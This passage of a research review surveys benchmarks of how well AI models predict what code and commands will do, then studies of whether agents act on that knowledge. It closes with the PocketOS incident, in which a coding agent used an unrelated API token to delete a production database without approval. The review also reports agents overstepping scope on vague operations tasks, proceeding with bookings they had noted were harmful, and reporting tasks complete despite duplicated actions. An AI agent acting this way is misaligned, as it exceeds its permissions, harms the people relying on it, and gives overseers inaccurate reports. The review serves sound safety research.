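In *CodeSense*, Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected code from 744 real projects in Python, C and Java, ran it and recorded the values at each step. They then asked models to predict, for example, the result of one statement, how many times a loop would run, or whether two pointers in a C program pointed to the same memory location.

No model got more than half of the single Python statements right, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini scored below 30% on single C statements. In slides for a 2026 conference, Roy and colleagues compared three models' scores with their CRUXEval scores. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 75% on CRUXEval to 37%, and the other two dropped by 20 and 25 points. Most of the models date from 2024, so the drops are now more informative than the scores.

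Library calls were among the hardest statements, even for common libraries such as `os`, and adding the called function's definition to the prompt helped little. Roy and colleagues conclude that the models don't know what these functions do. In some cases, though, the prompt may not have contained the answer. For example, `os.getcwd()` returns the folder the program is running in, which a model can't work out from knowledge of Python alone.

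The models did better when they could answer with a range instead of an exact value, provided the prompt included a few examples of how to do so. A range is often enough in practice, for example when someone wants to know whether an archive job will fill a disk.

*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) adds a counterfactual task to predicting what a program will do. In its benchmark, DexBench, a model first lists which lines of a program will run for a given input, then has to change the input so that the program takes a branch it had skipped. The second task resembles asking under what conditions a change would break something. The 445 programs come from older benchmarks, including CRUXEval, and have 10 to 78 lines. They are longer than most CRUXEval functions but not much closer to a live system.

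Claude Sonnet 4 got both parts right on the first try for 88% of CRUXEval programs, 69% of HumanEval programs and 55% of PythonSaga programs, which have the most complicated structure. Some small models could do the second part without the first. Llama 3.2 3B never listed the right lines, but on the HumanEval programs it found an input that reached the skipped branch 21% of the time. Many inputs lead to the same branch, so a model can sometimes find one without following the program.

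*SURGE* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2025) covers 1,160 problems in eight areas. *Demystify the Potential of Large Language Models as World Models of Code* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues) later renamed the benchmark WoC. Reasoning step by step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted the output of 96% of the ordinary Python programs. It scored 18 out of 100 on C++ programs whose behaviour depends on the compiler, language version or optimisation settings, and 17 on C++ programs with deliberate bugs.

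Those two scores measure how many words the predicted and real outputs share, so they aren't percentages of correct answers. Still, solving the compiler problems takes the same skill as knowing that `ROLLBACK` undoes a column rename in PostgreSQL but not in MySQL.

*SURGE* and *CodeSense* both used models that are now old, but *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) reports that more recent models also lose accuracy as programs get more complex. It warns that earlier benchmarks may overstate what models can do.

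### Whether a project's tests will pass

Bogomolov and Zharov, of the software company JetBrains, asked models to predict the result of running a test from a real software project. They built 435 cases from SWE-bench Verified, using tests that failed before developers fixed a bug and passed afterward. They ran the tests on both versions of the code, so the set contains both failures and passes.

Each of twelve models received the test and a large part of the project's code, including every function that the test would execute. This made the task easier than usual, because an agent would normally have to find that code first. The model then predicted whether the test would pass, how much memory and time it would need, and which functions and lines would use the most of each.

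Bogomolov and Zharov report the memory and time errors on a logarithmic scale. The table shows them as plain factors, so "5 times" means the model's estimate was typically about five times too high or too low.

| Model | Failing tests found | Correct when it predicted a failure | Typical memory error | Typical time error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5% | 98.7% | 5.4 times | 4.9 times |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.5% | 77.3% | 6.2 times | 8.8 times |
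| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.0% | 90.7% | 5.7 times | 22 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.5% | 82.1% | 6.8 times | 15 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.5% | 95.9% | 3.7 times | 3.8 times |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.5% | 83.3% | 5.3 times | 20 times |

The published percentages imply that 200 of the 435 tests failed. GPT-5.5 would then have correctly predicted 147 of those failures, with two false alarms, and Opus 4.7 would have correctly predicted 69, with 15 false alarms. Every model predicted fewer failures than there were.

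This bias makes a predicted pass much less informative than a predicted failure. Overall, 46% of the tests failed. Among the tests that Opus 4.7 predicted would pass, 37% failed, so its predictions of a pass were very weak evidence. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 19%.

Bogomolov and Zharov suggest that models rely on the wording of code instead of how it works, as they do when comments are misleading. A test's name usually describes a program that works, so this could well bias them towards predicting a pass. The bias could also be a reasonable expectation, since most tests in a healthy project pass, and a model that has learned this will need strong evidence before it predicts a failure. The projects' own developers had also missed the bugs, so the faulty code probably looked right to experienced people too.

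The format may have lowered the models' scores. The prompt asked for two to four sentences of reasoning before nine answers, and the study doesn't report whether the models could also use hidden reasoning first. It has no human scores for comparison, but an engineer who had to read up to half a million characters of code and explain her answer in four sentences would also miss failures. However, SWE-bench Verified has leaked into training data, so some models may have scored higher because they recognised the bugs.

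The models usually overestimated how long tests would take. For a test that takes four seconds, a typical GPT-5.5 error would give an estimate of about 20 seconds, and a typical Opus 4.7 error would give about a minute. Dividing every estimate by the same number wouldn't fully correct the errors, because the estimates also varied too little, and were too high for quick tests and too low for slow ones. Sonnet 4.6, which supervised the researchers' jobs during the study, kept predicting around 20 minutes for runs that took anywhere from seven minutes to two hours.

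Running time also depends on the machine, which the prompt didn't describe. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict the results of machine-learning programs. It gives the model the installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit along with the code, because all of these affect the outcome.

The models did worst at finding the slowest code. GPT-5.5's first five guesses included the slowest function in 17% of cases and the slowest line in 11%, and no model did better on either. Most of the functions the models named never ran. Some of those may be naming errors, since an answer had to give a function's exact full name. Scores would have stayed low even if each model's guesses had been in the ideal order.

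### What a command changes

Unlike most test runs, the commands that people worry about change the system. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict a command's changes to a system's stored data. Its 400 cases come from 167 small simulated systems, such as a property-booking system and a phone-login service. The model receives all of the system's current data, the command and the code that carries it out, and must predict the command's reply and every change to the data. The researchers ran each command to get the right answers.

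In one case the command marks a task as finished. These are the only two changes:

| Field of task T-002 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `status` | in progress | completed |
| `completed_at` | empty | 1774080132.66 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error because it treated the task as already complete, although the data in its prompt showed that it wasn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused because of an unfinished dependency it had made up, and MiniMax-M2.7's output stated that the task didn't exist.

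The case itself is also flawed, because the number in the last row is the time of the command in seconds since the start of 1970, and the prompt doesn't give the time. The benchmark counts a prediction as correct only if every value matches, so even a perfect understanding of the code would not have been enough.

The table shows how often models got the whole new state right with their reasoning turned off. The last column is for a small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task.

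| Values that change | Cases | Seven general models | Trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99% to 100% | 99% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22% to 50% | 58% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5% to 17.5% | 23.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4% to 28% | 12% |

A program that always answered "nothing changes" would score 100% on the first row, so that row is less impressive than it looks. The models sometimes gave that answer when it was wrong, and many predicted no changes even for commands that changed five or more values.

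Accuracy falls steeply as more values change, but not steadily. In a larger set with 100 cases for each number of changes, the models got 53% to 81% right when one value changed. The range fell to 22% to 39% with two changes and 1% to 6% with five, then rose to 6% to 24% with seven. Some large updates are easy because they repeat one pattern. When a command blocked ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar, nearly every model got all ten changes right. Working out several unrelated changes from the same piece of code seems to be hard.

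The models were especially likely to miss side effects. Among wrong predictions for commands that had three or more effects and should have created a new record, such as a log entry, 68% to 79% left out something new. In one example, returning equipment changes four values and adds a log record. GPT-5.4 got all four values right but made up the record's identifier, which the system generates when the command runs. The other models whose answers the paper describes missed the record, got its status wrong, or both.

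Models often predicted a command's reply correctly even when they predicted the resulting state incorrectly. Four of the seven models did this in 50% to 64% of their failures with three or more changes. A reply such as "Task marked as completed" is easy to guess from the command's name. Someone testing a model's understanding by asking what a command will report could therefore get a correct answer even if the model is wrong about most of the consequences.

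Some errors seem to come from models relying on general expectations instead of the code. One command added three wildlife observations, made more than eleven days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the system would reject them as duplicates made within a minute of each other. Three other models predicted that it would reject valid latitudes, including 38.75 degrees. Many real systems check for duplicates and impossible coordinates, but the code in the prompt would not have rejected any of these.

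### A simulator trained for the task

Liu and colleagues built their simulator by training a model with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 examples from systems outside the benchmark. The simulator got 45.3% of all cases right, compared with 42.3% for the best general model. It did better mostly on commands that changed one to four values, where it was up to ten points ahead of the strongest competitor. It had no clear advantage on commands that changed five or more.

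An earlier version of the model, trained only on commands that changed something, did slightly better on state changes but never gave the right reply to a command that failed or changed nothing.

The researchers then used the simulator to help generate new practice systems for training agents. This produced 204 systems that passed a quality check, compared with 191 from a much larger set of models, at less than a tenth of the cost. The quality check overlaps with the simulator's training data, as the researchers acknowledge, so the result is weak evidence that the simulator's predictions are more accurate in general.

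Still, a small model's success after a few thousand examples suggests that the general models fell short partly because they were unfamiliar with how these particular systems record things, as an engineer new to the systems would be.

### Reasoning and newer models

The main EnvSimBench results come from models run without reasoning, though few people would use them that way for this task. An appendix repeats the test with reasoning turned on, and the results barely change. On commands that changed something, the models scored 19% to 25% with reasoning and 10% to 23% without it. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained nine points, but GPT-5.4 scored 22.7% both times.

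That is surprising, because reasoning makes a large difference to predicting what programs do. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to hard programming contests. Each model had to predict the program's output for two inputs, one that led to a short run and one that led to a longer run. For the longer run, it also had to give the values of certain variables partway through a loop and again just after the loop ended.

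One program loops through a string of zeros and ones and updates a few counters for each character. The short input has five characters. The long one has 1,002, and the model has to give the values the counters hold before the 502nd pass.

The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, counting missing answers as wrong.

| What the model predicts | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
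|---|---|---|
| Output of the short run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Output of the long run | 77.0% | 32.5% |
| Values inside the loop | 65.5% | 7.5% |
| Values just after the loop | 63.5% | 11.8% |

A score of 77% on the long runs is remarkable for a model that can't run code, though the model may not have traced every step. The long string in the example repeats "01", so a model that notices this can find a formula instead of going through the loop 1,002 times. A good programmer would do the same, and finding the formula requires understanding the loop.

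The drop from the first row to the last has several possible causes, so Chen and colleagues don't attribute it to the length of the run alone. The longer inputs also involve larger numbers and different branches, and the questions about variables require several values at once.

On 30 cases that used a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks, GPT-5.6 Sol got 6 of 120 answers right and every other model got none. These cases cover only one routine, though, and nobody would do its calculations by hand.

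Reasoning helped a lot with these programs but very little on EnvSimBench, where seven quite different models got almost the same score with or without it. The test itself may be limiting their scores, and its requirement for exact matches certainly does. In one case, a login command changed five values, including a time. Qwen3.5-397B identified all five but guessed a time 34 seconds too late, so its answer counted as wrong.

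However, Liu and colleagues found clock readings and similar values in only 23% to 28% of the failures on commands that made three or more changes. Even if GPT-5.4 had got everything else right in all of those cases, and hadn't needed to predict these values exactly, its score on such commands would have risen only from 19% to about 42%.

Both studies also predate the newest models, and scores can change quickly. In Bogomolov and Zharov's results, GPT-5.4 found 23.5% of the failing tests and its successor, GPT-5.5, found 73.5%. If that trend has continued, current models may find nearly all of them. But GPT-5.5 was slightly worse than GPT-5.4 at estimating memory and time, so models can get better at predicting one kind of consequence without getting better at another.

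### What the results mean for the four views

Results on self-contained programs support the view that learning to write code teaches a model what code does. A model can't predict hundreds of long runs correctly by recognising familiar text, especially when researchers made up the input to a contest program. The evidence is weaker for commands with several separate effects, because EnvSimBench is the only one of these benchmarks devoted to them and its grading makes it hard to tell how much the models understood.

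The sceptical view explains models' mistakes better when they answer without reasoning than when they reason first. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol seems to rely on a quick impression of what a program does, which is often right about a short run but rarely right about the middle of a long one. The invented duplicate check seems similar. Sceptics can still cite the bias towards passing tests, but they would need to show that a strong model still has it when given plenty of time to reason.

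A lack of local facts can't explain most of these failures, because the researchers supplied those facts. GPT-5.4 missed more than three-quarters of the failing tests even when given all the relevant code. This is evidence against the strong view that models understand enough and only need information. The results don't show how often missing facts cause problems in live systems, where an agent must find the code itself and some of the facts are stored elsewhere, such as in an accountant's spreadsheet.

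Running the program or command would answer almost every question in these benchmarks easily and with certainty, which is a reason to test a change rather than rely on a model's prediction. GPT-5.5 was wrong about roughly one test in eight. Prediction is more useful where running something is expensive, dangerous or slow to show its effects, but these benchmarks contain few such cases.

None of them directly tests the shop's problem either, since the models only had to predict what would happen to the program or data in the prompt and were never asked which other programs would stop working.

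A variation on the experiment with simulated companies could separate the first three views. As before, some prompts would contain everything that determines the effects, and others would leave out the finance team's code. This time, half the scripts would do what their names and comments suggest, and the other half, like the shop's `archive-orders`, would not. Current models, with full reasoning, would predict which data and other programs each script affects, and researchers would ignore clock readings and generated identifiers when grading.

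If models did well whenever the prompt was complete, the optimists would be right about understanding, and any remaining failures would come from missing facts. If models failed on complete prompts mainly when the names were misleading, the sceptics would have a strong case. Models might also follow each script correctly but overlook the finance report, even with its code in the prompt. They would then understand individual programs without predicting how a change to one affects another, and neither better reasoning about single programs nor more local facts would be enough to prevent the failure at two in the morning.

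## Whether agents act on what they know about consequences

An agent can correctly predict that a rename will break the finance report and still run the migration. Prediction benchmarks can't detect this, so researchers have also tested whether agents become more careful when a mistake would do more harm. The agents often hardly change their behaviour. They may not know what their actions will do, may know but not think of it while working, or may think of it and go ahead anyway.

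### Vague requests in operations work

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderspecBench, which tests agents on 69 operations tasks, such as restarting a service, silencing an alert or deleting old build files. Each task is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool, and is worded in 32 ways. The wordings vary in how clearly they state what to do (four levels), how clearly they identify the target (four levels) and the blast radius (two levels). The files, tools and correct action are the same for all 32 wordings of a task.

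One task is deleting stale branches, which are abandoned lines of work in a code repository. With invented names, the clearest request might be "Delete the branch `old-banner` from the test repository". The user might instead write "delete the old one", which leaves the target unclear when there is also a branch called `old-search`. The user might only mention that the list of branches is getting long, which leaves the intent unclear. The user might also add that the whole company builds its releases from this repository, which means the blast radius is high.

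After each run, a program compares the system with its earlier state and reads the command log to check whether the agent did what the user intended, whether it touched a wrong target, and whether it went beyond the necessary scope.

| What the agent does | Intended action | Wrong target | Overscope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes `old-banner` | Yes | No | No | Safe success |
| Deletes `old-search` instead | No | Yes | No | Overstep |
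| Deletes every branch that starts with `old-` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Overstep |
| Deletes only `old-banner`, but with a command broad enough to match others | Yes | No | Yes | Overstep |
| Asks which branch the user means | No | No | No | Under-completion |

Under-completion isn't necessarily a failure, since asking is often the right response to a vague request.

The researchers tested five pairings of an agent program with a model, using two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, as well as DeepSeek-v4. Newer models may well do better. The researchers also turned off the prompts for a person to confirm each action, although Claude Code users approve 93% of such prompts, according to an Anthropic figure cited in the paper.

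| | Clearest target | Least clear target | Low blast radius | High blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Safe success, when it acted | 67.9% | 8.6% | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| Wrong target, when it acted | 9.6% | 75.1% | 37.3% | 37.6% |
| Overscope, when it acted | 31.4% | 87.0% | 54.9% | 54.3% |

When the target was least clear, the agents still acted more than half the time, and they were usually wrong. The higher blast radius barely affected how often or how well they acted.

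The paper's abstract gives the share of runs that crossed a boundary as 55.8% to 67.8%, depending on the pairing, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the share is 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes (36.8% of runs) and the most boundary crossings (46.3%), because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked a question.

Whether an agent asks the user a question also depends on its harness, the program that runs it. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option.

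### Why a careful agent might also ignore blast radius

The drop from 65.5% to 64.0% is small partly because DeepSeek-v4, which didn't change, has more weight in the pooled result than the others. In three of the five pairings, the agent acted less often when the blast radius was high, though only by 3 to 5 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code also asked questions slightly more often, in 47.1% of runs compared with 42.0%.

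A perfectly careful agent might not change much either. The rule for deciding whether to update a dependent component before a change also applies to asking a question. If $q$ is the probability that the agent has picked the wrong branch, $L$ the cost of a mistake and $c$ the cost of asking, it should ask whenever

$$qL > c$$

Suppose asking the user takes ten minutes, and recovering from deleting the wrong branch takes one hour in a test repository and ten hours in a shared one. If the probability $q$ that the agent has the wrong branch is 10%, the expected loss is six minutes in the test repository and an hour in the shared one, so the agent should ask only in the shared one. If the agent is certain it has the right branch, it should go ahead in both. If $q$ is 50%, it should ask in both, because the expected loss is 30 minutes even in the test repository. The amount of damage a mistake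 would do therefore affects whether the agent should ask only when it is fairly sure but not certain.

This doesn't fully excuse the agents in the benchmark, which often acted when the target was very unclear. A careful agent would have asked about most of those requests at either blast radius. But the comparison would be more informative if it covered only requests where a larger blast radius should change the decision.

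The higher blast radius is also described only in the request, so an agent that reads about a company-wide repository and then finds a small one with a few branches might reasonably discount the warning.

The agents went beyond the necessary scope most often on infrastructure and monitoring settings, at 77.2%, compared with 16.0% for release pipelines. Ji and colleagues attribute this to shared settings, which affect more than the object the user named. Some agents may not have known what else a setting affected. The benchmark can't distinguish ignorance from carelessness, because nobody asked the agents what they expected to happen.

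### Repeating an action that may already have worked

Newer models have a better record on one kind of consequence, the effects of retrying or abandoning a request that got no reply. For example, when an agent tells a payment service to charge a customer and gets no reply, the charge may or may not have gone through. Retrying could charge the customer twice, and giving up could mean she never pays.

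*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on this problem with six simulated services, including billing, email and deployment. The models were told to make sure every action happened exactly once, and they could ask an operator questions. The table shows how often an action happened more than once with the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| What went wrong | What the agent could learn by checking | Duplicates |
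|---|---|---|
| The action worked, but the reply got lost | That it had worked | 0.5% |
| The action worked, but the service reported an error | That it had worked | 8% |
| The request was still on its way and took effect after 90 seconds | Nothing until it took effect | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice and reported success | It had no reason to check | 74% |

The network caused the duplicates, so the 74% doesn't mean that agents repeated their actions. The first row shows that strong models know an action may have succeeded even when no reply arrives, and that they act on this by checking before they try again.

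Checking before retrying fails when the first request is delayed rather than lost. The agent finds nothing and sends a second request, and then both take effect. Li proves that, without a known limit on the delay, no strategy based only on checking can always avoid this and still finish the job. A delayed request looks exactly like a lost one until it arrives, so an agent willing to retry a lost request will also retry a delayed one.

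An agent can still ask the operator. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to post a company's announcement on LinkedIn and got no reply. It looked for the post, didn't find it and posted again, so the announcement appeared twice. When GPT-6 Astra hit the same fault, it asked the operator, and the announcement appeared once. Across all the delayed requests, Opus 5.5 caused duplicates 68% of the time and Astra 25%.

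The strongest models caused duplicates in roughly 30% of cases when a service let them check whether a request had gone through, because they trusted a check that couldn't show delayed requests. When the service offered no such check, they asked the operator in 87% of cases and caused duplicates in 13%.

Agents showed no sign of being more careful when they couldn't undo an action. After an unclear failure, they re-sent irreversible messages, such as emails, without checking 9.6% of the time, and repeated reversible actions 6.3% of the time, a difference that could be chance. Adding a warning to each tool that repeating the action would duplicate it didn't reduce duplicates, which occurred 24% of the time with the warning and 22% without it. Strong models probably knew about the duplication already.

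When Li instead removed the user's request for every action to happen exactly once, duplicates that the agent could have avoided by checking rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models, and from 4% to 7% for the stronger ones. The request contains no information about how the services work, so the weaker models must have known enough to check in many of these cases but did so only when the user made the request.

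In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task. Many of these agents probably did not know that anything had gone wrong.

Some services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The best remedy was to have every service accept these keys, which did not depend on better judgement by the agents. The agents then used the keys in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

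### Agents with a simulator to consult

If an agent doesn't know what an action will do, it could try the action in a simulator first. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models would do this. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, finding an object in a building, moving blocks with a robot arm and solving a box-pushing puzzle. At each turn, the agent could act in the environment or try its actions in an exact copy of it.

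| Model | Runs that used the optional simulator | Success without a simulator | Success with it optional | Success with it mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Most of the models did slightly worse with the simulator, and all nine did worse when they had to use it. Agents misused it by simulating the same plan repeatedly without ever carrying it out, misreading the results, or using it to confirm one idea instead of comparing several. They also often discounted its results and became more confident in their first guess.

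Some runs in the mandatory condition probably failed because the agent ran out of turns, which makes the results less damning than they look. Each run was limited to 15 turns, and a simulation used up a turn like a real action. When simulation was mandatory, GPT-5-mini's average run grew from 7.2 turns to 13.3, with 9.7 simulations per run.

Ignoring the simulator can also be sensible. An agent looking for an object can walk into the wrong room and walk out again, which takes no longer than simulating the mistake. A simulation is worth a turn mainly when the real action could do lasting damage, as on the frozen lake, where falling into a hole ends the run. GPT-5 gained most on that task, going from 77% without the simulator to 89% with it optional and 91% with it mandatory. Part of the gain from the optional simulator was luck, because adding it changed the outcome of 25% of the lake runs,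 but GPT-5 used it in only 20%. Even so, the result suggests that a stronger model can benefit from looking ahead when mistakes are permanent.

These models are now old, and none of the tasks involved software. The closest equivalent for the online shop would be a copy of the database where an agent can test a change before making it in the real one. Going by this experiment, an agent given such a copy might not use it, or might not change its plan when the finance report fails there.

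### Lacking, not consulting and not weighing

Suppose the shop's agent renames the column and the finance report breaks. The agent may not have known that anything else read `total`. It may have been able to name the report if asked, but didn't consider it while working on the migration. Or it may have written in its notes that the report would probably fail, but given that too little weight and gone ahead because the user wanted the rename finished by Monday.

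In the formula, an agent that lacks knowledge has a wrong value for $q$ or $L$. An agent that doesn't consult its knowledge never makes the comparison. An agent that gives its knowledge too little weight makes the comparison but behaves as if $L$ were smaller or $c$ were larger than it is.

An older study, *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a wide gap between what models know and what they do. It built three tests from the same 328 risky runs. Models recognised more than 98% of the risks from a short description and 60% to 88% from the full record of a run. When they had to continue the task themselves from just before the risky step, they acted safely only 5% to 26% of the time.

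The first two figures are too high, because every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. But general safety instructions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of safe actions from 18% to 55%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 16% to 69%. Like the request for actions to happen exactly once, those instructions contained no facts about the specific cases, so these models seem to have had knowledge that they didn't apply until given a general reminder.

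*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, reports that two small models often recognised harmful requests but carried them out anyway. The parts of the network associated with safety were much less active when a model was performing a task than when it was judging whether the task was harmful. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a possible mechanism, which is that the models may not have been using what they knew while performing the task.

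Agents sometimes consider the consequences of an action only after taking it. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that cancel a customer's flight before looking for a replacement, then find none and report the problem. The researchers also tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version of the task and hold back on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

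The clearest evidence that agents give too little weight to what they know comes from office tasks. In a typical task from *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page shows that the session uses a hot tub at 40 °C, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. No page mentions the conflict. In a harmless version of the task, the water is at 32 °C.

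Most of the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tested made the harmful booking in 71% to 92% of runs with reasoning turned off, and in 18% to 52% with it on. When the user's request stated the conflict in one sentence, the rate fell to between 1% and 22%. Reasoning evidently helped the models put the facts together. But when reasoning models still made the harmful booking, they had often first written down the conflict, such as that the water was too hot for the client, so those failures didn't come from lacking the knowledge or failing to recall it. One version of DeepSeek wrote down the conflict in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, and the other reasoning models examined did so in 50% to 69%.

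Two annotators reviewed 36 of the conflicts and neither would have gone ahead with any of the bookings, so people don't seem to regard these bookings as a matter of taste. In a separate comparison, the agents responded somewhat less often to budget limits than to safety limits. A broken finance report is more like a budget problem than a danger to a pregnant client, so agents may well give it even less weight than they give safety risks.

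The proprietary models made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs. For some, this was partly because they also left many harmless bookings unfinished, but GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort completed 84% of the harmless ones. At least one recent model can therefore act on what it knows about consequences and still complete most harmless bookings.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) also gives a technical example of an agent acting on what it knows about consequences. A user asks the agent to remove a repeatedly failing step from a storage script. The step restores the storage system's access policy. When the agent had no saved notes about the user's preferences, it avoided the unsafe action in all ten runs. In one reply, it pointed out that removing the step could leave the storage less restricted and asked the user to confirm.

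Training may explain why agents give consequences too little weight. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that training, benchmarks and product statistics all reward agents for proceeding. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a completed task and none for anything else. If asking a question ends the run, it scores zero, the same as deleting the wrong database, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of success. An agent trained on such scores would learn to treat $L$ as zero. This explanation is plausible, but developers also train models to avoid harm, and the argument doesn't establish which influence is stronger in a given model.

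### A test that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test the three explanations by having the same model forecast the effect of a change and then make it. They could again use simulated companies, with a rename that breaks a report in only some of them. The agent would be able to find the report's code and either update the report or ask someone before making the change. Researchers would run separate copies of the model in each company under four conditions.

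| Condition | If the model lacks the knowledge | If it doesn't consult the knowledge | If it gives the knowledge too little weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the effects without acting | Misses the report | Predicts the failure | Predicts the failure |
| Make the change | Breaks the report | Breaks the report | Breaks the report |
| Forecast the effects, then make the change | Breaks the report | Protects the report | Breaks the report |
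| Learn the true effect from the prompt, then make the change | Protects the report | Protects the report | Breaks the report |

The copy that only makes the change must not see the forecasting question, because the question might make it more careful. The question should be open, such as "What will this change affect?", because "Will this break the finance report?" reveals most of the answer. Both copies need the same files and the same opportunity to search them. Otherwise, a good forecast might only mean that the forecasting copy had looked in more places.

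Any interruption might make a model more cautious, even if it had nothing to do with consequences. To check for this, some copies of the model should answer an unrelated question before they act, such as how long the change will take. If they protect the report as often as the copies that forecast the consequences, the forecast itself isn't what helped. Again, the test should include some renames that don't break the report, because otherwise a model that always stops to ask would appear to perform perfectly.

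The researchers could then measure how much weight a model gives to a failure. Suppose the model estimates a 30% chance of breaking the report, and updating the report first would cost 5. If it gives the failure full weight, it should update the report first whenever a failure would cost more than about 17, since 30% of 17 is roughly 5. If it does so only once the cost of a failure reaches 100, it is treating the failure as if it cost about a sixth of the stated amount. The prompt would have to state these costs and say that they matter to the user. Otherwise, the model might reasonably assume that the user cares more about finishing quickly.

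To test the effect of blast radius, the researchers would vary how many programs actually depend on the column, rather than only the wording of the request. If a model forecast more damage as the number of dependants rose but behaved the same way, it would be giving the extra damage too little weight. If its forecasts didn't change either, it would be failing to foresee the extra damage.

Zhou and colleagues have come closest to this test, because they asked models about the same pages the agents had seen and compared the answers with what the agents did. Nobody seems to have done the same for technical changes, where the harm usually affects another program and may not appear until the agent has finished.

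The results would also help a team choose a remedy. An agent that lacks knowledge needs better information or a realistic trial, while one that doesn't consult its knowledge might only need a harness that makes it write a forecast before any change it can't undo. Neither remedy would help much with an agent that foresees the damage and goes ahead. Developers could train such agents to give more weight to the effects of their actions. However, in Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, small models that learned to confirm destructive actions with one set of tools didn't reliably do so with new ones. Until training works better, the harness would have to block the change unless somebody approves it.

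## What failures in live systems show

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS without needing anyone's approval, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway.

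### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours later. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a disk that Railway provides for a service's data. The deletion required an API token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

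The agent then sent Railway one `volumeDelete` request for the volume that held the production database. Railway's system deleted the volume, including the backups on it, in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored the newest backup it could find, which was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

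A few days later, Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It differs from Crane's on three points.

| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had narrower powers? | No, every token can do everything | Yes, but this one had the broadest access, and the setup process didn't make the choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | They went with the volume | They looked unavailable, but Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters |
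| What did PocketOS get back? | A three-month-old backup | All its data |

Crane seems to have been wrong about the tokens, since Abdelwahab describes some that work only in one project or environment. But none of those is limited to web domains, the only access Crane needed.

The last row mostly reflects timing. On Monday 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes the post and calls the recovery apparently complete. Crane had been furious with Railway two days earlier, so his agreement is good evidence that the recovery happened. The evidence that it was complete is mainly Railway's word, and Abdelwahab doesn't explain what happened to any bookings customers had entered in the old copy over the weekend.

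Some records of the case were never updated with later information. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss". Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data.

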